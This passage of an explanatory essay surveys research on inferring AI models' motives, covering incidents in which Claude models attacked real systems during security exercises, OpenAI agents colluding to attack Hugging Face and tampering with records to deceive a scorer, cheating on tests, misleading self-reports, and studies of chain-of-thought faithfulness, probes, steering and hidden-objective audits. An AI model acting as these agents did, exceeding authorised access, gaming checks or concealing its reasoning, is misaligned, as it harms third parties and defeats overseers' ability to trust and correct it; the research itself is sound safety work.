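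Schoen's results also leave open whether a model avoids a consequence because it wants to avoid it or because it assumes the user wants to avoid it. The team counted only the first motive as seeking deployment. A test could separate the two by having the user say they would be glad to see the model withdrawn. A model that wanted only to please the user would then have no reason to score badly.

### Playing along

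According to the role-play hypothesis, a model may also misbehave because it takes its situation for a game or a story in which nothing is at stake, and does what seems to be expected of it. Rajamanoharan and Nanda found signs of this in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often treated a test as a puzzle that called for an unconventional solution, or as a simulation without consequences in which it should play along. Lindner and colleagues found that Gemini models sometimes recognised that a test was designed to detect a particular bad act and then deliberately performed it.

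If the role-play hypothesis is right, recognising a test can make a model behave worse, so a test for bad behaviour may overstate what the model would do if it thought the situation was real. People usually worry about the opposite, that a model will behave better when it recognises a test and so look safer than it is.

If the hypothesis is right, a model will stop misbehaving once it has reason to think someone could really lose out. The forensics team found that Gemini 3.5 Flash often cheated at puzzles and that instructions did little to prevent it. When the team had it play against a human, nearly all the cheating stopped. This fits the hypothesis, but the model may instead have been more cautious because a person was there to notice.

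### What Claude said it believed

Real incidents test the role-play hypothesis more strictly, because their consequences are real however the model describes them. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems during security exercises. The exercises were supposed to be sealed off from the internet, and the models were told they were, but someone had set them up incorrectly.

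In July, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the simulation. It later decided it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. The fuller assessment used the models' reasoning, their answers to questions inserted partway through the record, reruns with altered evidence, and measurements of internal activity.

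In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software in a public repository while repeatedly describing its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, and the copies classified 79% of it as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly acknowledged such signs in only 1% of its steps. It could evidently recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

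Anthropic then reran the model from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, with stronger signs that the target was real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still went ahead in about 45% of runs, as it had without the new evidence. If the model had gone ahead because it believed the target was simulated, weakening that belief should have made it stop more often.

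When a message stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, though in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model took some account of whether the system was real, but it stopped only when that was certain. A hunter who fires into a bush after hearing that someone may be behind it does not know that he will hurt anyone, but he has not made an innocent mistake either. The definitions of misalignment and mistake leave such a case unclassified. Anthropic calls the model's behavior recklessness and counts both this and its biased reading of the evidence as forms of misalignment.

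Other results suggest that the model continued partly because of its own earlier steps. It stopped at once in 90% of runs when Anthropic reminded it which systems it was allowed to touch, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. It also admitted to possible harm more often when Anthropic told it that its answer would stay private, in 27% of answers compared with 13%. This is some evidence that its public answers were less than candid, but the wording of the question could also explain the difference, since Anthropic found that wording affected the answers.

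Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had almost the same name as the fictional one in its exercise. It did not claim that the company was simulated. When Anthropic inserted questions into the record, it said that the company was real 89% of the time and that it was authorised to access the company's system 75% of the time. These answers suggest that it would be moved by evidence about permission and not by evidence about reality. Anthropic tested both:

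| What Anthropic added to the record | Reruns in which Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 69% |
| A registration record showing a years-old business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Two kinds of evidence had very different effects, which is good reason to think the model's behaviour depended on its assumption that it had permission. That assumption does not excuse the model, because the model had almost never questioned it and, whenever Anthropic asked who had given permission, conceded that nobody had.

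Good behaviour can be as hard to interpret as bad. An unreleased Anthropic model broke into several systems, recognised the name of a real company, and stopped, which suggests it had done harm only by mistake. When Anthropic reran it from that point, however, it stopped within ten steps in only 5.5% of runs. It never stopped when Anthropic replaced the company's name with an invented one, and always stopped when Anthropic began its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Believing the company was real therefore made the model much more likely to stop, but it was lucky to have reached that belief in the original run.

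*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) examines a separate incident in July, during testing by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. In reruns it sometimes did so even when the prompt made clear that the person was real and that it should not attack. It also attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that the attack would harm a real person. These results are stronger evidence against a sincere belief in the simulation than Anthropic's, because in Anthropic's reruns a plain statement was enough to stop the original plan.

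Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents to compare its models. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating that their surroundings were fake. Because this was true, we can't tell from the statements whether the models had honestly inferred it or were using it as an excuse.

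### Why hundreds of agents joined an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents on their ability to exploit flaws in software. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined about 1,300 records of the agents' actions and reasoning to find out why.

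Many of the agents had tasks that nobody could complete in the intended way. They had worked out how to produce the right answers by other means, but believed that an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify them. They were wrong about this, since OpenAI was not using such a check. An AI system classified the reasons that 100 agents gave in their chains of thought for joining the attack during its busiest hour. An agent could have several:

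| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared equipment or passwords | 66 |
| To see what they could find | 44 |
| To carry out an assignment from another agent | 25 |
| To reset the software they had to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents | 21 |

The classifier labeled the scorer as the main reason for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or earlier records as the main reason for about 30%. These reasons are hard to tell apart, because an agent might want earlier records to learn how the scorer worked.

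There is stronger evidence that the agents knew they were doing something unwanted. They often wrote that the attack was outside their task, and Wijk and colleagues found no case in which an agent concluded that it was an intended part of the test. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then continued because the task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. This behavior is misalignment under the definition based on what the user wanted. A few agents limited what they did on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part, so the situation did not force them all to join.

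The agents' efforts at concealment are also evidence about their aims. At least 20% of them showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their actions. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated purpose was always to deceive the scorer, not people. They also tried to get past automated security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from humans. This behavior fits a wish to pass the test better than it fits a plan to escape human control. But hardly any of the agents considered warning a human, and none gave a warning.

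Some agents ran experiments on themselves that could end their own attempt, so that others would learn from the result. This is not strong evidence that they cared about the others' success, because many of the volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances and had little to lose. Better evidence comes from agents that left devices behind to send information to the others after their own run was over, when doing so could no longer help them. Even these agents may have been treating messages from other agents as instructions, because an OpenAI researcher said that some of their training had rewarded collaboration.

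The investigators could not run counterfactual tests to decide between these explanations because they had no access to the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had withdrawn it. Giving the same agents tasks they could complete, for example, or telling them that nobody would read their records, would have helped. The evidence of motive therefore comes mainly from what the agents wrote and did.

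The investigators also had to leave much of the reading to AI systems, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attackers. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, and they did not have time to check the classification of motives carefully. In the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, readers objected to this reliance on AI, to the lack of experiments, and to OpenAI's power to set the questions and remove non-public information. Another reader pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the investigators back to look at more data. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from what they note in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

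### How much evidence is enough

The forensics team proposes testing its methods on pairs of models that do the same harmful thing for different reasons. In one pair, the first model has to repay a friend but has secret instructions to send money to an address that differs from the friend's by one letter. The second model simply repays the friend, but the researchers then edit its record to replace the friend's address with the wrong one throughout. Both records end with a payment to the wrong address, but only the first model meant to send it there. A good investigation should incriminate the first model and clear the second. Since the researchers know the answer, they can count how often an investigator gets it right, which nobody can do for Mythos 5 or the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

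Success on such pairs may not carry over to a model whose bad motive came from ordinary training, or to one that hides its motive well. The team expects capable, misaligned models to misbehave mainly where they have a plausible excuse. It also thinks some questions can be settled only by looking at many cases. For instance, when a model presents unfinished work as a success, a single record may not show whether it was dishonest or incompetent. If it does so more often when nobody is checking, dishonesty becomes more likely.

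In June 2026, other researchers called for shared standards for studies that describe AI failures in human terms, such as deception or sycophancy. They proposed a scale of evidence levels and a checklist for finding a study's weaknesses. They argued that researchers had read too much into what models do because of vague concepts, fragile sets of test questions, poor experimental design and too few causal interventions. They were particularly concerned about studies that inform decisions on whether to release a model or how to regulate it.

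A scale like this is more useful than a single threshold for proof, because a company can respond to a suspicious act in many ways short of withdrawing the model. A one-in-ten chance that a model deliberately deleted its monitoring code might not persuade a sceptic that the model was misaligned, but it could justify closer supervision that makes the model somewhat less useful.

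## A model's written reasoning, self-reports and internal states

The agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote about their reasons. Like the dinner guest's answer, what they wrote is good evidence only if they would probably have written something else had their motives been different. The same test applies to a model's answers to questions about its reasons, and to the patterns of activity researchers find inside it.

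### Planting a hint

A chain of thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects what produced the model's output. To measure this, researchers need to know at least part of what produced the output, and the simplest way to know is to plant it. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did so in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1:

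1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different answer. The hint might be a remark that a Stanford professor favours C, or a piece of the scorer's code that contains the answer.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the chain of thought admits that the hint played a part.

After a correction for changes of answer that would have happened by chance, Claude's written reasoning mentioned using the hint 25% of the time on average, and R1's did 39% of the time. The figures fell to 20% and 29% for hints that a well-behaved model should not have used, such as the scorer's code. Reasoning that left out the hint was longer on average than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space does not explain the omissions.

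Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where they could earn full reward by choosing a wrong answer that a hint pointed to. The models learned to do this more than 99% of the time, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of cases.

An admission is much stronger evidence that a model used a hint than silence is that it didn't. Suppose a model that uses a hint admits it 25% of the time, and a model that ignores the hint falsely admits using it 1% of the time (an invented figure). An admission is then 25 times as likely from a model that used the hint as from one that ignored it. Silence is only about 1.3 times (0.99 / 0.75) as likely from a model that ignored the hint as from one that used it.

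However, these hints were so easy to use that a model could copy the letter C without needing to write down any reasoning. In August 2025, METR repeated the test with hints that took several steps to decode, and the models' reasoning almost always showed the decoding. A chain of thought should therefore be more informative about a complicated break-in than about a tendency to agree with professors.

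### The reason Kimi cited least

A chain of thought may include the most important reason among several others without showing which mattered most. Aditya and Gerson studied such a case with Kimi K2.5, another Moonshot model. They asked it to improve an email seeking investment in a company in Myanmar. The company's files included a legal review showing that its main client was using the product to watch and target an ethnic minority. In 65% of runs, Kimi blew the whistle by adding a warning to the email. It never did so when the review contained nothing troubling.

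The researchers then had Kimi justify each change it made to the email. In the runs with a warning, it cited the protection of investors 100% of the time, legal compliance 97% and ethics 84%. Editing the files and instructions suggested a different order of importance:

| Change | Runs in which Kimi added a warning |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The client watches vehicles instead of people | 35% |
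| The review says that investors face no risk | 54% |
| The review says that the company's work is lawful | 56% |
| The instructions no longer say that the task is automated | 51% |

Removing the ethical problem made the most difference, although Kimi had cited ethics less often than the other two reasons. When the researchers asked Kimi to rank its motives, its answers agreed better with the experiment, because it put human rights first most often. A model will often list every respectable reason it can for an act, and asking for a ranking at least makes it choose among them.

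The vehicle edit may have removed more than the ethical problem, because a company that watches vehicles also exposes its investors to less legal risk and bad press. Part of the 30-point drop may therefore be due to Kimi's other motives. These motives can also substitute for one another. Moving the company from Myanmar to Sweden had no significant effect on its own, but it cut the rate from 19% to 3% once the researchers had removed several other reasons for a warning.

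Who would read the email mattered even more than its ethical content. Kimi added a warning in 88% of runs when the email was going to the company's board, but in only 23% when it was going to a regulator and 11% when it was going to landlords. If Kimi had been trying only to stop the surveillance, it should have warned the regulator often. Kimi seems to have needed both an ethical problem and a reader who could lose money by not knowing about it. Its concern for investors was therefore more than an excuse, even if counting how often Kimi mentioned that concern exaggerates its importance.

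Researchers can also test a written reason by removing it from the chain of thought. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, R1 was about to take a maths test when it found a note from an earlier copy of itself. The copy had made the test too easy, so that nobody could properly assess models for use in autonomous weapons. When the researchers asked whether R1 had noticed anything suspicious, it said no in 46.9% of runs. It often wrote in its chain of thought that it was the same model and should act consistently with its earlier self.

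When the researchers made R1 rewrite sentences about the earlier copy whenever they appeared, the rate of concealment fell to 33.0%. The sentences therefore had some effect on concealment, unlike those about self-preservation in the blackmail tests. The rate fell much further, to 7.4%, when the note came from a human whistleblower instead. This suggests that the note's author also influenced R1 in ways that did not depend on what R1 wrote.

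### Reasoning that reveals less

Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommended reading models' reasoning for signs that they intend to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (December 2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, used the UK AI Security Institute's tests of new models to report that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than expected. Recent models can solve harder problems without writing out their working, and are better at keeping particular content out of their reasoning when told to.

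Both changes make METR's result less reassuring. If a model can work out a complicated hint without writing anything, a lack of written reasoning about the hint no longer shows that the model ignored it. The omission tests explicitly told models to leave things out, so they do not show how often models do this unprompted. Still, finding nothing incriminating in a recent model's reasoning is less reassuring than finding nothing in an older model's. Even so, the institute holds that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning.

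### Asking the model

Psychologists who asked people how they had chosen between rental homes had to estimate from the choices how much weight each feature had actually carried. With a language model, researchers can set those weights. In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o and a smaller version of it to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays. They drew the weights at random, so natural light might count for far more than quiet, or even count against a flat. The training examples contained choices but never stated the weights.

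Plunkett and colleagues then asked the models how much weight they gave each attribute. The reported and true weights correlated at roughly 0.5. Further training the models to describe some of their weights correctly raised the correlation to roughly 0.75 for decisions not used in that training. This training also improved their descriptions of decisions for which nobody had given them weights.

If the models had only repeated what people usually want in a flat, their reports would not have matched random weights. The experiment therefore rules out the explanation Nisbett and Wilson gave for many human reports, that people fall back on common theories about what causes choices. It does not establish that the models observed their own decision-making, because training on the choices may have taught them a fact such as "light matters most", which they could use both to choose and to answer.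 Such a report is still accurate, but a model may be worse at reporting influences it has not learned in this form.

Models can also describe broader traits they acquire in training. Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained to make risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, although the training examples contained no such description. It would be more useful if a model could report that it had become dangerous. Researchers have tested this in models with emergent misalignment, where training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model harmful on unrelated subjects.

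Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong answers to trivia questions or on insecure computer code. They then retrained the same models on correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were and asked the models to rate themselves, for example as harmless or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, the averages were:

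| Training | Harmfulness of answers | Self-rated harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, including the originals, harmfulness and self-ratings had a correlation of 0.79. The two measures need not match exactly, because the researchers counted only the most harmful of ten answers to each question. But retraining on correct trivia cut self-ratings by about 77% and harmfulness by only about 39%, so a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have overestimated how well the repair worked.

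A model's self-ratings can also contradict its behavior. In another experiment, researchers trained Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model from Alibaba, on six kinds of bad material, including insecure code and bad medical advice. Among the resulting models that gave harmful answers, some described themselves as misaligned and others as aligned AI systems. If both kinds of model exist, we can't conclude anything from a model calling itself aligned unless we know which kind it is.

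Models learn to write from human text, which is full of people explaining their conduct, so a model can give a plausible human reason whether or not that reason affected what it did. Developers also train models to describe themselves in particular ways. A model trained to say that it is helpful and harmless will probably say so whatever its aims are, so the likelihood ratio for that answer is close to 1. If the model instead calls itself harmful, its answer is more informative because it goes against this training. But the model may say this because it is playing a villain consistently, not because it has any access to what is driving its behaviour.

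The wording of a question can change a model's verdict on its own conduct. Aditya and Gerson asked Kimi K2 Thinking to guess a secret number, using feedback that was wrong 30% of the time. Kimi often cheated by reading the file that contained the number. When the researchers asked it afterwards whether this was a legitimate solution, it said yes about 80% of the time, but it never said yes when they phrased the question in the third person. Kimi evidently had the knowledge needed to condemn the act, so its first answer looks more like an excuse than a misunderstanding of the rules. But it could have failed to use that knowledge while it worked.

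Other models also judge their own conduct leniently. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes tests in which five models from OpenAI and Anthropic took forbidden shortcuts in 8% to 14% of runs. When the UK AI Security Institute asked the models about the shortcuts afterwards, they called them wrong less than half the time.

### Probes, features and steering

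A language model turns each piece of text it reads or writes into long lists of numbers called activations, which pass through the layers of its network. These activations are the model's internal states. Researchers can record all of them, which nobody can do with a brain, but they still have to work out what the numbers represent.

A probe is a small program meant to detect one concept in a model's activations. Researchers train it on activations from, for example, honest and dishonest statements, so that it learns to tell them apart. The simplest kind multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. With activations of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of 0.5, 1 and 1, the score is 1 − 1 + 3 = 3. A standard formula, 1 / (1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.95 that the statement is dishonest. Real probes work the same way with thousands of numbers.

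A probe finds only the concept that its makers chose in advance, but a sparse autoencoder does not require them to choose one. It is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a large set of components, called features, using only a few at a time. Researchers then read the texts in which a feature is active and name it, for example "flattery". The name is their interpretation, and it may fit some of those texts better than others.

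Suppose a probe for "this is a test" gives a high score just before a model behaves well. The model may have behaved well because it recognised the test, or it may have recognised the test but behaved as it would have anyway. The probe's score would be high in both cases, so it can't distinguish the two explanations. This problem goes beyond that of reverse inference from brain scans, because it remains even if the probe is never wrong about the concept.

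Models hold information that they don't use. In 2021, Abhilasha Ravichander, Yonatan Belinkov and Eduard Hovy found that probes could read properties such as the tense of a verb from models trained on tasks for which those properties were useless. The same year, Yanai Elazar and colleagues erased grammatical properties from a model's activations and found that how easily a probe could read a property did not indicate how much worse the model became at predicting words without it.

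To find out whether an internal state drives behaviour, researchers have to change it. One method is steering. They run the model on pairs of contrasting prompts, such as honest and dishonest ones, and take the difference v between the activations. They then add a multiple of this difference to the model's activations h during another task:

h′ = h + αv,

where α sets the strength of the push. If adding an "honesty" direction makes a model confess to something, the direction can affect confessions. That still does not show what happened in the original run. A push may be much stronger than anything that occurs naturally, just as a large dose of caffeine can keep someone awake who was in fact awake because of a noisy neighbour.

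Removing a direction is a more relevant test. If researchers remove the direction they think represents a concern for survival, and the model stops blackmailing people but keeps its other abilities, that concern becomes a much better explanation for the blackmail. If the blackmail continues, the concern was not necessary for it, unless another part of the network took over its role. The direction may also represent more than its label suggests, so researchers need to check what else changes, as they do when they edit a prompt.

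Researchers can also use steering to check self-reports. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activations for a concept to Claude models while asking whether they noticed an injected thought. At the most effective injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named the concept about 20% of the time, and it almost never claimed to notice one when Lindsey had added nothing. A model that was only guessing could not have named the right concept so often. The experiment shows that models have some access to their internal states, but that this access is unreliable.

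### Audits with a known answer

Researchers have also tried such methods on models they had given a hidden motive. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to seek high scores from a reward model, a program that scores answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing the reward model's odd biases, such as scoring recipes higher when they included chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases, but left the rest out of this second stage.

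The model also satisfied scorer preferences that it had only read about. A separate habit for each preference it had practised would not explain this, so the result is good evidence that the model had acquired a general aim of pleasing the scorer.

Four teams that did not know the aim then tried to discover it. Three had access to the model's internals and training data, and all three succeeded using methods that included sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and unusual prompts. The fourth could only talk to the model, and failed. The exercise showed that an audit can succeed, but it covered only one model, so it does not establish which methods work in general.

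For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or being loyal to a country. They implanted some behaviours with example conversations and others with documents describing the behaviour, then trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, ending each investigation with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right.

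| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary conversation | 35.5% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that writes varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that has the model write the user's side | 53.2% |
| Conversation, and a helper model that starts the model's answers for it | 51.6% |
| Conversation, and steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

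The most effective tools did not use the models' internal states. Tools that read or changed those states helped with some of the models that had learned from documents, raising the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on those with the weaker training against confession. They made almost no difference for models that had learned from example conversations. Part of the difficulty was that the investigating agent sometimes ignored useful clues or could not tell them from noise, so a more capable agent might get more out of the same internal evidence.

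AuditBench measures how often an investigator finds a hidden behaviour in models that all have one, so its success rates do not show how often an investigator would report one in a model that has none. Suppose a method flags 58% of models with a hidden behaviour. If it also flags 5% of models without one, the likelihood ratio for a flag is about 12. If it flags 40% of models without one, the ratio is only 1.45, and a flag is very weak evidence of a hidden behaviour.

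### Motives that nobody planted

AuditBench gives a reason to doubt that success on implanted behaviours carries over to natural motives. The best tool found more than 80% of the behaviours models had learned from documents, but it was far less helpful with behaviours learned from conversations. If success depends so much on how researchers implanted a behaviour, they cannot assume similar success with a motive that arises gradually in ordinary training. Training on documents about a behaviour may also leave traces that make the behaviour unusually easy to find.

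A planted motive is also usually simple to state. Marks and colleagues had written down the chocolate-loving model's motive, so they could check the auditors' answers against it. Kimi's warning to investors came from several interdependent motives that one sentence would not have captured. But AuditBench may be harder than real life in one respect, because its researchers trained the models to resist confessing, while a model with an accidental bad habit may have no tendency to hide it.

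Investigators of Claude Mythos 5's attacks during the UK AI Security Institute's tests had no known answer to check their conclusions against. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took forbidden actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. Newer models behaved better when investigators tested them later. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether the models behaved better because of better training or because they detected that they were being tested. Both explanations predict good behaviour in a test, so more tests of the same kind will not show which is right.

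The same uncertainty affects decisions about whether a model is safe to use. Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that no settled methods exist for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. When a company reports good results on alignment tests, outsiders can hardly tell whether training improved the model's aims or taught it to do well on the tests.

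Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless argues that its models' misalignment poses a low risk of catastrophe. Part of the argument is that severe misalignment across a model's behaviour in general is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad results, details of how it trained the current models, and its assessment of their behaviour. It judges that each of these alone makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", and that together they make it "very unlikely".

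However, these grounds may not be independent. Anthropic lists among the limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes. If they do, they could have misled Anthropic about both earlier and current models.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the argument for METR in October 2026. Their fairly brief assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, was based on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its success in giving the models good aims. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic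 had left out of the public version also led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

A judgement based on models' limited ability has to change as models improve, even if their motives stay the same. To reach the same conclusion about a much more capable model, METR would need better evidence of what it was trying to do.
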